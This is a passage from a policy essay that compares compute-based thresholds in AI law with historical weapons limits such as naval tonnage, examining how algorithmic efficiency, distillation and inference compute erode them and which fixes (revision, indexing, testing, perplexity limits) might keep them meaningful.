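Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to treat such forecasts with some caution. Both the count and the forecast depend on outside estimates of compute, and Kaplan says these have been too high for Claude. The error probably matters more at 10^26, where many models were thought to be only slightly above the threshold. Leading developers can also choose smaller training runs. According to an analysis summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI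 concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The analysts expected GPT-6 to reverse this.

### Too many models and too few

A single compute threshold can cover models it should exclude and also miss models it should cover, but only if developers differ in efficiency or the rule has more than one target. Otherwise, models would rank the same by capability as by compute, and a misplaced threshold would make only one of these errors.

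Because developers are not equally efficient, a fixed cutoff can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. Suppose company A needs a quarter of the compute that company B needs to train an equally capable model. A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and B trains one with 2 × 10^25. A could match B's model with only 5 × 10^24 operations, so B's model is the weaker of the two, yet a cutoff of 10^25 covers B's model and misses A's. Moving the cutoff can't fix this, because any cutoff low enough to cover A's model also covers B's. These numbers are invented, but a fourfold gap is modest beside estimates of how much efficiency leading laboratories gain in a year or two, and McCandlish's belief that Anthropic is ahead of its peers implies some gap of this kind.

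Both errors can also occur when a rule has two purposes, as the EU's cutoff of 10^25 operations does. One purpose is to identify the leading models, but the cutoff now catches dozens that are far behind them. The other is to guard against a fixed danger, such as help with biological weapons, and for that the cutoff is now too high. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since late 2023, a developer can match what took 10^25 operations then with about 3.3 × 10^23, and every model trained with an amount between those figures escapes the presumption. A government that responds only to complaints from developers above the cutoff will raise it, which helps identify the leaders but weakens protection against the fixed danger.

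### Hooker, Ball and the largest models

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute cutoffs in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models keep outperforming much larger ones. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. She says models as small as Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperformed it within a year.

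The gap between the two models is smaller in operations than in parameters. Llama 3 8B is about 22 times smaller than Falcon, but its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama about 7 × 10^23, by the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, a ratio of roughly 5. Falcon was also not an efficient model for its time, so the objection about Grok 3 applies here too. Neither model came near 10^25. The example is good evidence that compute is a poor way to rank mid-sized models, but it doesn't show how well compute works for ranking the models at the top, which the laws were written for.

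The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Hooker's argument more directly. In May 2025, Redwood Research judged that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which had the largest known pretraining runs at the time, did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute. GPT-5 then outperformed GPT-4.5 with less total training compute, and some of the Claude models that led the field in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

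In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a single model's training compute was always a rough trigger for regulation. They think it has become a worse one since reasoning models arrived, because developers now gain a great deal from reinforcement learning and from letting a model run longer. They would base regulation on the company instead. Europe and California have partly addressed the concern about reinforcement learning by counting it towards the total. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 even with reinforcement learning included, so the fuller count does not make 10^26 an effective cutoff.

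Defenders of cutoffs reply that the most capable models still tend to use the most compute. The evidence supports this well for models built with the same methods. In each of the three Llama families, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, as Ho and colleagues expected. A laboratory that finds a better method also usually applies it to a larger run. Kaplan, who stresses algorithms, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If Nesov and Greenblatt are right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models were above 10^26 when they came out.

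So the reply holds up as a tendency, with some important exceptions, and it is a decent defence of a cutoff that is meant to find the leaders. It does much less for a cutoff that guards against a fixed danger, because a capability that first appears above the line doesn't stay there. If the first model to have it used R times the cutoff, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, others can reach it below the line after

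log(R) / log(g) years

If the first model with a given capability takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, developers can match it with 10^26, the cutoff, after one year if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or after about seven months if it grows sixfold. If the first model takes 10^27 operations, the delay is 2.1 years or 1.3 years. During that time, officials can read the developer's reports, learn what the model can do and prepare for models that match it with less compute. The cutoff is therefore useful as an early warning even after equally capable models can be trained below it. This works only if the first model is above the cutoff. When a model that advances the frontier takes less than 10^26 operations, as some of Anthropic's did, officials who rely on the cutoff get no notice.

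## Where the comparison with military equipment fails

The analogy works only if the causes that make weight limits decay would have the same effect on compute cutoffs, despite the differences between weapons and AI models. At least seven differences could matter. Some would make a compute cutoff decay faster than a weight limit, and others would help lawmakers notice or repair the decay. Most of these differences have some parallel in military equipment.

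| Difference | Effect on a compute cutoff | Does military equipment lack the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read training compute off the finished model | Cheating is easier and decay is harder to measure | Mostly |
| Copying is almost free, and distillation passes on ability | Faster decay, mainly through distillation | Yes |
| Capability grows after training | Faster decay | No, but refits are slower and easier to see |
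| Efficiency changes within months | Faster decay | Ships and tanks do, electronics and drones do not |
| A legislature can amend the cutoff | Slower decay, if it acts | No, several weight limits were domestic rules |
| Testers can try a model before release | Decay is easier to notice | Partly |
| One model has many uses | Different rates of decay for different dangers | No |

### Training compute leaves no mark on the model

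An inspector can work out a ship's displacement years after its launch from the shape of its hull and how deep it sits in the water. But a finished AI model is a file of parameters that doesn't record how many operations the developer used to produce it. Two models with the same number of parameters take up the same disk space, even if the developer trained one on ten times as much text.

Outsiders can still make rough estimates of training compute. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes how people estimate a model's number of parameters by asking it about obscure facts, and when it was trained by asking it about dates. But operations depend on parameters multiplied by tokens, so a good estimate of size supplies only one of the two factors. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post by backslashN, guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations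 for its Opus 4 models. After the company's disclosure in December 2026, he cut his guess to about a quarter of that, from well above California's cutoff to below it.

Developers could prove the total if they kept the right records during training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a security processor that attaches a "receipt" to each intermediate result, so that an auditor could trace the receipts back to the untrained model and add up the operations. In another scheme, from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the developer gives its full training record to a data centre that both sides trust, and the data centre re-runs parts of it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a method that needs less computation, combining quick checks of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs. The leading models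 are probably hundreds of times larger than the largest they tested, which had about 2 billion parameters. Work on verification between rival states is still at an early stage. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from June, includes questions for researchers about which threats and technical approaches they should concentrate on.

Reporting a false compute figure, like reporting a false tonnage for the *Graf Spee*, is cheating rather than decay of the legal category. Naval Gazing also mentions "extensive cheating by the Japanese" under the naval treaties. A domestic regulator is better placed to catch cheating than a rival navy, since it can demand a company's records and the bills from whoever rented it the chips.

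Secrecy makes decay harder to measure. According to IT之家, McCandlish accepted that publishing its figures would hurt Anthropic competitively. Lawmakers who want to know how much capability 10^26 operations now produce therefore depend on outside guesses or on what companies choose to disclose.

One advantage of counting past operations is that a developer can't undo them, whereas a crew can take armour off a tank before an inspection. Military rules occasionally relied on past events too. The Treaty of Versailles let Germany replace a battleship twenty years after its launch, and a refit couldn't change the launch date.

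### Copies and distilled models

A company that has trained a model can copy it in minutes and run thousands of copies, limited only by its chips, whereas a navy pays nearly as much for a second cruiser as for the first. Training-compute thresholds therefore have no equivalent of the naval treaties' limits on a fleet's total tonnage. Copying doesn't make the category less accurate, though, because every copy has the same training history as the original.

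Distillation makes the comparison with military equipment less accurate. The Soviet Union's Tu-4 bomber was a close copy of American B-29s that had landed in Siberia in 1944. It did not fly until 1947, and it weighed about as much as a B-29, so any weight limit that covered the original would have covered the copy. A distilled model can have much of its parent's ability but a far smaller compute total of its own, so it may fall below a compute threshold that covers the parent.

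An Epoch AI article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy staff gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the performance of the larger model it was distilled from, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute. If that compute ratio held for a larger model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the smaller one would need only 9 × 10^24 and fall below even the European cutoff. The ratio may well differ for today's much larger models, but developers do distil them. Meta, for instance, trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth.

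Developers also use compute to build reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI points out that regulatory counts leave out this compute, although the quality of the reward models' scores strongly affects what the main model learns.

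A distilled model learns from the outputs of a stronger model, and training that stronger model usually requires crossing the compute threshold. Distillation therefore weakens a rule against a fixed danger more than a rule aimed at the few leading developers. The first company to reach a dangerous ability may still have to report it, but a follower that distills its model may not. The first company may not have to report either if it works in another country.

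### Capability added after training

Navies refit ships, often with large effects. The American battleship *Iowa* entered service in 1943 with guns that could fire about 38 kilometres. It returned in 1984 at much the same displacement, carrying cruise missiles with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres. Upgraded missiles can change as much. By a common approximation, a nuclear warhead's ability to destroy a hardened target is proportional to

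(explosive yield)^(2/3) / (average miss distance)²

so a guidance system that halves the miss is worth as much as an eightfold increase in yield. The Missile Technology Control Regime's limits on payload and range would not register the change at all.

The Washington Treaty restricted the rebuilding of old battleships because the naval negotiators knew about refits. AI lawmakers have partly done the same by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the training total. But this has a limited effect because some of this later training brings large gains for few operations. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent more compute. The score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48 to 77 per cent, partly because o1 also does more computation before it answers. If GPT-4o had taken 9 × 10^24 operations to train,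 both models would have been below the European cutoff.

Anthropic's figures show a similar pattern. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, with 137 compared with 149.

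Inference compute doesn't count towards any training total. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the effect of inference compute by giving the same AI agents increasingly large token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the results on cyberattack tasks as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to about 4 hours. About 8 per cent of the cyber tasks could be solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

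The gains from a larger token budget depend on the task. On software engineering tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that a larger budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak. Cyberattacks, which are among the dangers lawmakers mention most often, are one of the tasks that a larger budget helps most.

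Compared with training, the extra compute for one task is tiny. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so for an imaginary model that uses 500 billion parameters, 50 million tokens take

2 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^7) = 5 × 10^19 operations

That is one two-millionth of 10^26. Adding it to the training total would not push a model over any cutoff, but a budget of that size made the difference between a 2-hour horizon and a 14-hour one.

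In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the European, American and British compute regimes do not address inference. He suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. The hundredfold difference is illustrative, not measured. AISI's results show that a given model can do more with more inference compute, but they don't measure how much training compute this replaces.

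Using more compute at inference probably weakens a cutoff meant to catch a fixed level of danger more than one meant to catch the few leading models. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a larger token budget tends to widen the best models' lead and keep them in the same order. But a smaller model can reach a level of ability that the drafters thought would take a very large training run, if the user lets it run long enough.

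The navy that refits a ship is also the party that signed the treaty, and it has to put the ship in a dockyard for months, often in view of foreign attachés. Any customer can raise a model's token budget in an afternoon, even though the legal duties fall on the developer. Customers can also connect a model to outside tools. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, which makes a Claude model much better at programming in this way, without further training.

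### Months instead of decades

Compute thresholds go out of date much faster than tonnage limits did. Engine power rose by about 7 per cent a year between the battleships *Nelson* and *North Carolina*, which were begun fifteen years apart under the same tonnage limit. If a conference had spent two years revising the limit, engine power would have risen by about 14 per cent in that time. Even at the low estimate for AI, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If a legislature takes two years to act, it falls to a ninth.

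The pace of AI progress also changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many tests rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. McCandlish expects progress to speed up again as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Lawmakers could schedule future threshold reductions in a statute, but a schedule based on the 2023 rate would have been wrong by 2025.

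Some military equipment changes just as quickly. The export limit on computers rose 27-fold in six years, and in Ukraine both sides have altered the radios and software of their drones within weeks to defeat new jammers. Change was slow in the naval cases because ships depend on steel and shipyards, and equipment that depends mainly on electronics and software has never changed that slowly.

One advantage of fast replacement is that a corrected cutoff would soon apply to most of the AI models people use. A warship could serve for twenty years or more, so the powers had to accept ships designed under an old limit, whereas companies replace their leading AI models within months. The exceptions are models whose parameters the developer has published, since anyone with a copy can keep running it.

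### Who is bound, and who can change the number

Armies chose infantry labels for their own use, so the labels bound nobody. Naval treaties bound rival states, which had to agree on any change and could leave with two years' notice. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 bind companies, which can't veto changes and can't withdraw while they do business in those places.

This should make a compute cutoff easier to fix than a tonnage limit. California's legislature can lower its cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25 operations without Anthropic's consent, whereas the signatories of the 1936 naval treaty needed Japan's consent to keep the 14-inch limit on battleship guns. Companies can lobby against a change or threaten to move elsewhere, but they can't start building without limits as Japan did.

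The contrast is between treaties and domestic law, and weapons have been subject to both. The US Army's 5,000-pound limit was a domestic rule. Defense secretaries could have revised it, but they mostly made exceptions instead. Legislators who can amend a compute cutoff may likewise not do so in time.

An international limit on AI would bring back the problems of the naval treaties. One proposal is *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that calls for a halt to advanced AI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23, and require governments to report runs of 10^22 or more. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twenty times the proposed limit. The draft borrows from arms control, citing the Washington Treaty's list of ships to scrap, but it also lets a technical secretariat change the figures. That would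 avoid the trouble in the missile regime, where every member can block an amendment, though it could not stop a country from leaving.

States would also have to check on each other. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects a worse version of this dispute over AI. The same data centre may serve commercial customers and military programmes, so an inspector who checks a compute total could learn much more than that. A state that fears spying will limit access. The other side will then be less sure of compliance and demand more access, which will increase the first state's fear. A regulator dealing with a domestic company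 faces a milder form of this problem, mostly about trade secrets.

### Testing a model before release

Naval officers could test a ship's speed, armour and gunnery in peacetime, but they couldn't find out how it would perform against an enemy until it fought one. The *Graf Spee*, for example, looked stronger than any of the cruisers that drove it into harbour. Developers and government testers, however, can give an AI model the tasks that worry them, such as breaking into a practice network, before its release.

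The tests are imperfect. They use practice networks, which lack the defenders who would respond to an attack on a real one. The results also depend on how many tokens the model may use. AISI has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it. Anyone who writes a legal limit in terms of test results will have to specify the number of tokens allowed, just as the naval powers had to decide whether to include fuel in a ship's weight.

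Testing lets AI regulators check every few months whether training compute still tracks dangerous capabilities. The drafters of tonnage limits never had a comparable way to check weight against fighting power. If models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations begin to pass tests for the capabilities that the threshold was meant to catch, officials can see that it has decayed without waiting for a disaster. Testing doesn't slow the decay, and it reveals decay only among the models that somebody tests.

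### One number for many uses

Treaty negotiators could usually say what a tank was for, but an AI model may translate letters, write software and answer questions about viruses. A single compute total has to represent all these abilities.

Efficiency has improved at different rates for different abilities, so the same cutoff can decay faster for some dangers than for others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Over about two years, advances shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 11-fold on a test of difficult mathematics. Individual models from the same developers also varied more on the mathematics test, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for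 it.

A developer can target a particular ability in this way without increasing general capability much. A general cutoff is therefore likely to be least reliable for narrow abilities that somebody has worked hard to improve, which is one argument for a separate biological cutoff like the one in the American order of 2023.

Military categories covered more varied uses than this contrast suggests. Cruisers scouted for the battle fleet, protected convoys and raided enemy trade. The missile regime covered the Global Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, and the computer limits covered both machines for designing warheads and machines for playing games. The missile and computer rules went wrong largely because one measurement covered several uses. They are better guides to AI than the tank treaty, whose drafters had a single kind of vehicle in mind.

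### Does AI have an equivalent of naval tonnage?

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, rejects the comparison. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, which urges the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing, says, "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." It argues that a model's parameter count doesn't track its capability, and that an observer can't tell a research programme that obeys a treaty from one that breaks it.

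The first reason is about parameters, but existing laws mostly count operations. The European Commission's examples show that parameter counts and operation counts can rank models differently. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest input to AI for governments to regulate. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make and which officials can count and keep from particular buyers. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide. On this view, training compute is AI's closest equivalent to tonnage.

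Mertens and colleagues' results show how near it is. They estimated the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = b × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

in which "period" stands for progress that everyone shares, "developer" for a company's own methods, and "remainder" for whatever is peculiar to one model. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 per cent correct to about 69. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, but only 32 per cent of the variation among all 809 models. After allowing for the developer and the release period, the more efficient models (at the 90th percentile) got 41 times as much from each operation as the less efficient ones (at the 10th). An efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations could therefore match an inefficient one at 10^26.

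The figure for the frontier may be too high. It depends largely on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute among the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. If they measured this growth from Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, their usual formula implies about 4 × 10^27 operations for GPT-4.5. That is four times Greenblatt's guess for Mythos, a stronger model that came out later. If their estimate is too high, they would attribute to scale some of the improvement that came from better methods. Their data also end in March 2025, before the release of the Claude models that led the field with fewer than 10^26 operations.

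Tonnage was also an imperfect guide, as the *Mogami* and the *Deutschland* showed. R Street seems to compare AI with an idealised version of tonnage. Compute probably ranks the largest models of a given year about as well as tonnage ranked warships, but it does much worse across several years or among smaller models.

R Street's second reason, about detection, is stronger. Daley replies that a large training run is reasonably visible, since it needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise calls compute one of the most promising ways to verify what AI developers do. But a run is visible because it is large, and better algorithms keep reducing the size of the run needed for a dangerous capability. Daley himself says compute is not "a permanent proxy", partly because inference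 can add abilities without a new training run.

The Washington Treaty is also a poor example of a treaty failing because of bad verification, since Japan left it openly. According to Naval Gazing, the treaty stopped an arms race despite the cheating, and it gave Japan far more tonnage than its economy could have supported in an open competition. R Street gives a better example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a large scale. AI training is easier to detect than a weapons laboratory as long as it takes tens of thousands of chips, but it will become similarly hard to detect if that number falls far enough.

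### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues offer another comparison, between training a model and enriching uranium. Natural uranium is less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to a few per cent for most power stations and around 90 per cent for weapons. Both processes are long and expensive, need a scarce physical input, and can produce something useful or dangerous depending on how far they are taken. Governments track uranium from the mine onwards, and Sastry and colleagues think they could track AI chips in a similar way. Chips may even be easier to track, because some steps in making them depend on a single company, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has at least six manufacturers.

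Nuclear regulators also use a numerical cutoff, classifying uranium as highly enriched at 20 per cent uranium-235. The figure means nearly the same today as it did decades ago because the physics of fission hasn't changed. An inspector can measure enrichment on the material itself, as with a ship's weight. No comparable law of nature connects 10^26 operations to a level of capability, so what a model trained with that much compute can do depends on what programmers have learned since the threshold was set.

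Technology did change how uranium is enriched. Gas centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity that older diffusion plants needed for the same work, and centrifuge plants are much easier to conceal. The 20 per cent line stayed accurate, but enrichment became harder to detect. Better algorithms also make AI training harder to detect, and they change what the compute cutoff means, because the same amount of compute then produces a more capable model.

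Sastry and colleagues list further limits to the comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they can uranium. A capable model also has a wider range of uses than enriched uranium. The most serious difference is that a group with a model's leaked parameters can skip the training and needs only enough chips to run it, while a group with a leaked bomb design still has to find uranium. The difficulty of finding uranium has helped to keep the number of nuclear states low.

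## Ways to keep a cutoff meaningful

When a compute cutoff decays, lawmakers can change the number, tie it to a quantity that changes over time, reduce its legal consequences, or measure something other than compute. Most of these options already appear in a law or a detailed proposal, and each works better against some kinds of decay than others.

### Changing the number

The simplest answer to drift is to keep counting operations and revise the figure. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 cutoff when necessary to make it "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that can change the cutoff without repeating the full legislative process. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time.

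The article names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the cutoff. The first is usually a reason to lower it and the second a reason to raise it, so the Commission can also find support for leaving it unchanged, as it has done so far.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions in SB 53. Under the law, the definitions should cover models at the frontier, and the department should prefer ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. These three criteria favour a count of operations. Legislators would still have to pass a bill, and one passed during 2027 would probably take effect in January 2028. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, a threshold that was right when the department recommended it would by then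 be three times too high.

In general, if lawmakers revise a fixed-danger cutoff every T years and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the error just before each revision is

g^T

With a threefold gain each year and a revision every two years, a cutoff that starts at the right figure is nine times too high by the time it is revised. Lawmakers can reduce the worst error to a factor of three by starting at a third of the right figure. The cutoff is then three times too low at first, correct after a year and three times too high at the end.

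Governments often revise legal cutoffs late. The United States was late to revise its limits on computer exports, even though exporters were pressing for a change. With AI, much of the pressure comes from people who want a higher cutoff, and in late 2026 they were arguing with Anthropic about a federal cutoff.

Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June, and it used the same figure in a bill it drafted. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on 17 October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His post appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used for the leading models.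 According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he thought the costs for smaller developers could give richer laboratories an advantage.

Sacks is right about the trend. By Clark's estimate, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $10 million in 2024. If the number of operations per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the same run will cost about $1.4 million in 2030, which many startups could afford. His figure of 10^27 may also be right for the largest models. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times a cutoff of 10^25.

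Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued for the lower cutoff on 4 December. IT之家 reports that he thinks regulators should consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run. The lower cutoff makes sense if the rule is aimed at a fixed danger, because even if training efficiency only triples each year, 10^25 would now be about three times too high to match what 10^26 meant in October 2023.

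The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Sacks objects mainly to covering startups and Anthropic recommends rules for large developers. A federal law could combine a threshold of 10^25 operations with a revenue test like California's, which is set at $500 million. But this would exempt small companies even if their models were dangerous, and a startup would probably want to know how long its exemption would last.

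Lowering a cutoff achieves little if crossing it has few consequences. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that other critics of Anthropic's bill, who were AI safety advocates, thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it.

### Tying the number to the leaders

An indexed cutoff adjusts automatically, without a new vote. Kumar and Manning's version, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would cover a fairly steady number of new models each year. This addresses Sacks's worry that a growing number of ordinary models will exceed a fixed cutoff.

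A developer would have trouble knowing in advance whether it was covered, because the cutoff depends on how much compute a rival used in training, and companies keep those totals secret. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish one cutoff each January for the whole year. The cutoff would be slightly out of date by December, but developers could plan around it.

A more serious problem is that one unusually large run can raise the cutoff for every developer. If the largest run took 10^27 operations, the cutoff would be 10^26, and it would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, just as California's does. The index corrects for growth in the largest runs, but it still treats efficient and wasteful developers alike. If the law is meant to address a fixed danger, the cutoff also moves in the wrong direction, because it rises as the leading developers use more compute.

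Lawmakers can avoid the first of these problems by indexing the cutoff to capability instead of compute. The Commerce Department did this in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which restricted exports of the parameters of closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so the restrictions would have loosened as open models improved.

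This made sense for an export rule, because a foreign buyer who can download a better model for free gains little from a smuggled one. But a single company, possibly in a country outside the Commerce Department's authority, could have ended the controls on many American models by publishing its own model. A clause like this would also work poorly in a rule against biological weapons, because a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen is still dangerous after someone publishes another that does the same.

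The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials therefore never had to decide in a real case which of two models was more powerful. They would have needed capability tests, and the ranking of two models can easily change from one test to another.

### Compute as a first filter

A cutoff that misclassifies many models does less harm if crossing it only leads to a test. Soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposed this approach. Regulators would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities and restrict only the models that had them.

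The article also describes how to choose the threshold. Officials knew that GPT-4 could not design a biological weapon, so they could set the threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what they expected GPT-5 to need. If tests of GPT-5's generation found nothing dangerous, they could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation.

This procedure works only if algorithms don't improve. Suppose officials test models trained with 10^26 operations, find them harmless and raise the line to 10^27. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then 2.1 years later a new model trained with 10^26 operations will be as capable as one trained with 10^27 when they raised the line. The earlier tests did not cover models that capable, and the law will no longer require anyone to test the new one. Officials can safely raise the line only if it is measured in effective compute. Transformer explicitly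 leaves aside whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run, but a regulator who followed its advice would have to decide.

The essay's argument for having a filter is stronger. Testing every new model would require thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of models that could not plausibly be dangerous, and many startups could not afford the tests.

Transformer also relied on the observation that the leading language models had consistently been trained with the most compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this pattern was convenient because large pretraining runs needed scarce chips and energy, which officials could track, and scaling laws let them predict roughly what a new model could do. Reasoning models weakened this connection between compute and capability, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests it has since weakened further.

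To cover models that fall below the threshold, Transformer suggests counting compute for reinforcement learning or inference, or including any model about as capable as those above the threshold. Some versions of SB 1047 had a capability clause like this, though the essay calls it "a bit of a fudge". A developer below the threshold would have to test its model to find out whether the clause applied, which brings back some of the burden the threshold was meant to avoid.

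A cheaper patch would be for officials to test a random sample of models below the line. If one in twenty of those models had a dangerous ability, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 79 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79

That would tell officials that the line was too high, though not which of the untested models to worry about.

If models above the compute threshold then go through testing, lawmakers should set the threshold fairly low, because testing can clear harmless models above it, while dangerous models below it are never tested. A higher threshold makes more sense for a rule like the Treasury's, where crossing it leads directly to a ban.

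By December 2026, proposals in Congress were strengthening the second stage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills: a draft SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would go furthest, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Because blocking depends on an evaluation, the bills rely less on any single number than a ban with a compute cutoff would. However, a licensing system still needs a way to decide who has to apply.

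### Limiting pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring something closer to capability. During pretraining, a model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is low if it gave a high probability to the token that actually came:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

Perplexity is e^loss, the same measure on another scale. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

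Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a lot of text. He wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, under which developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the programs that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

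Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity (the same as loss) falls to between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's private sample of code, but he does not know what those capabilities will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that range is close to the loss of the model in the example above.

Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit accounts for more efficient training methods. If a developer finds a method that needs a third of the operations, its models reach the limit with a third of the compute. In the earlier formula, loss depends on a(t) × m, so a loss limit works roughly like a limit on effective pretraining compute, but nobody has to estimate a(t). Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who calls perplexity a better guide than compute for this reason.

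That protection covers only the first stage of training. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, in his reply, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, both drew on the two companies' published measurements. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

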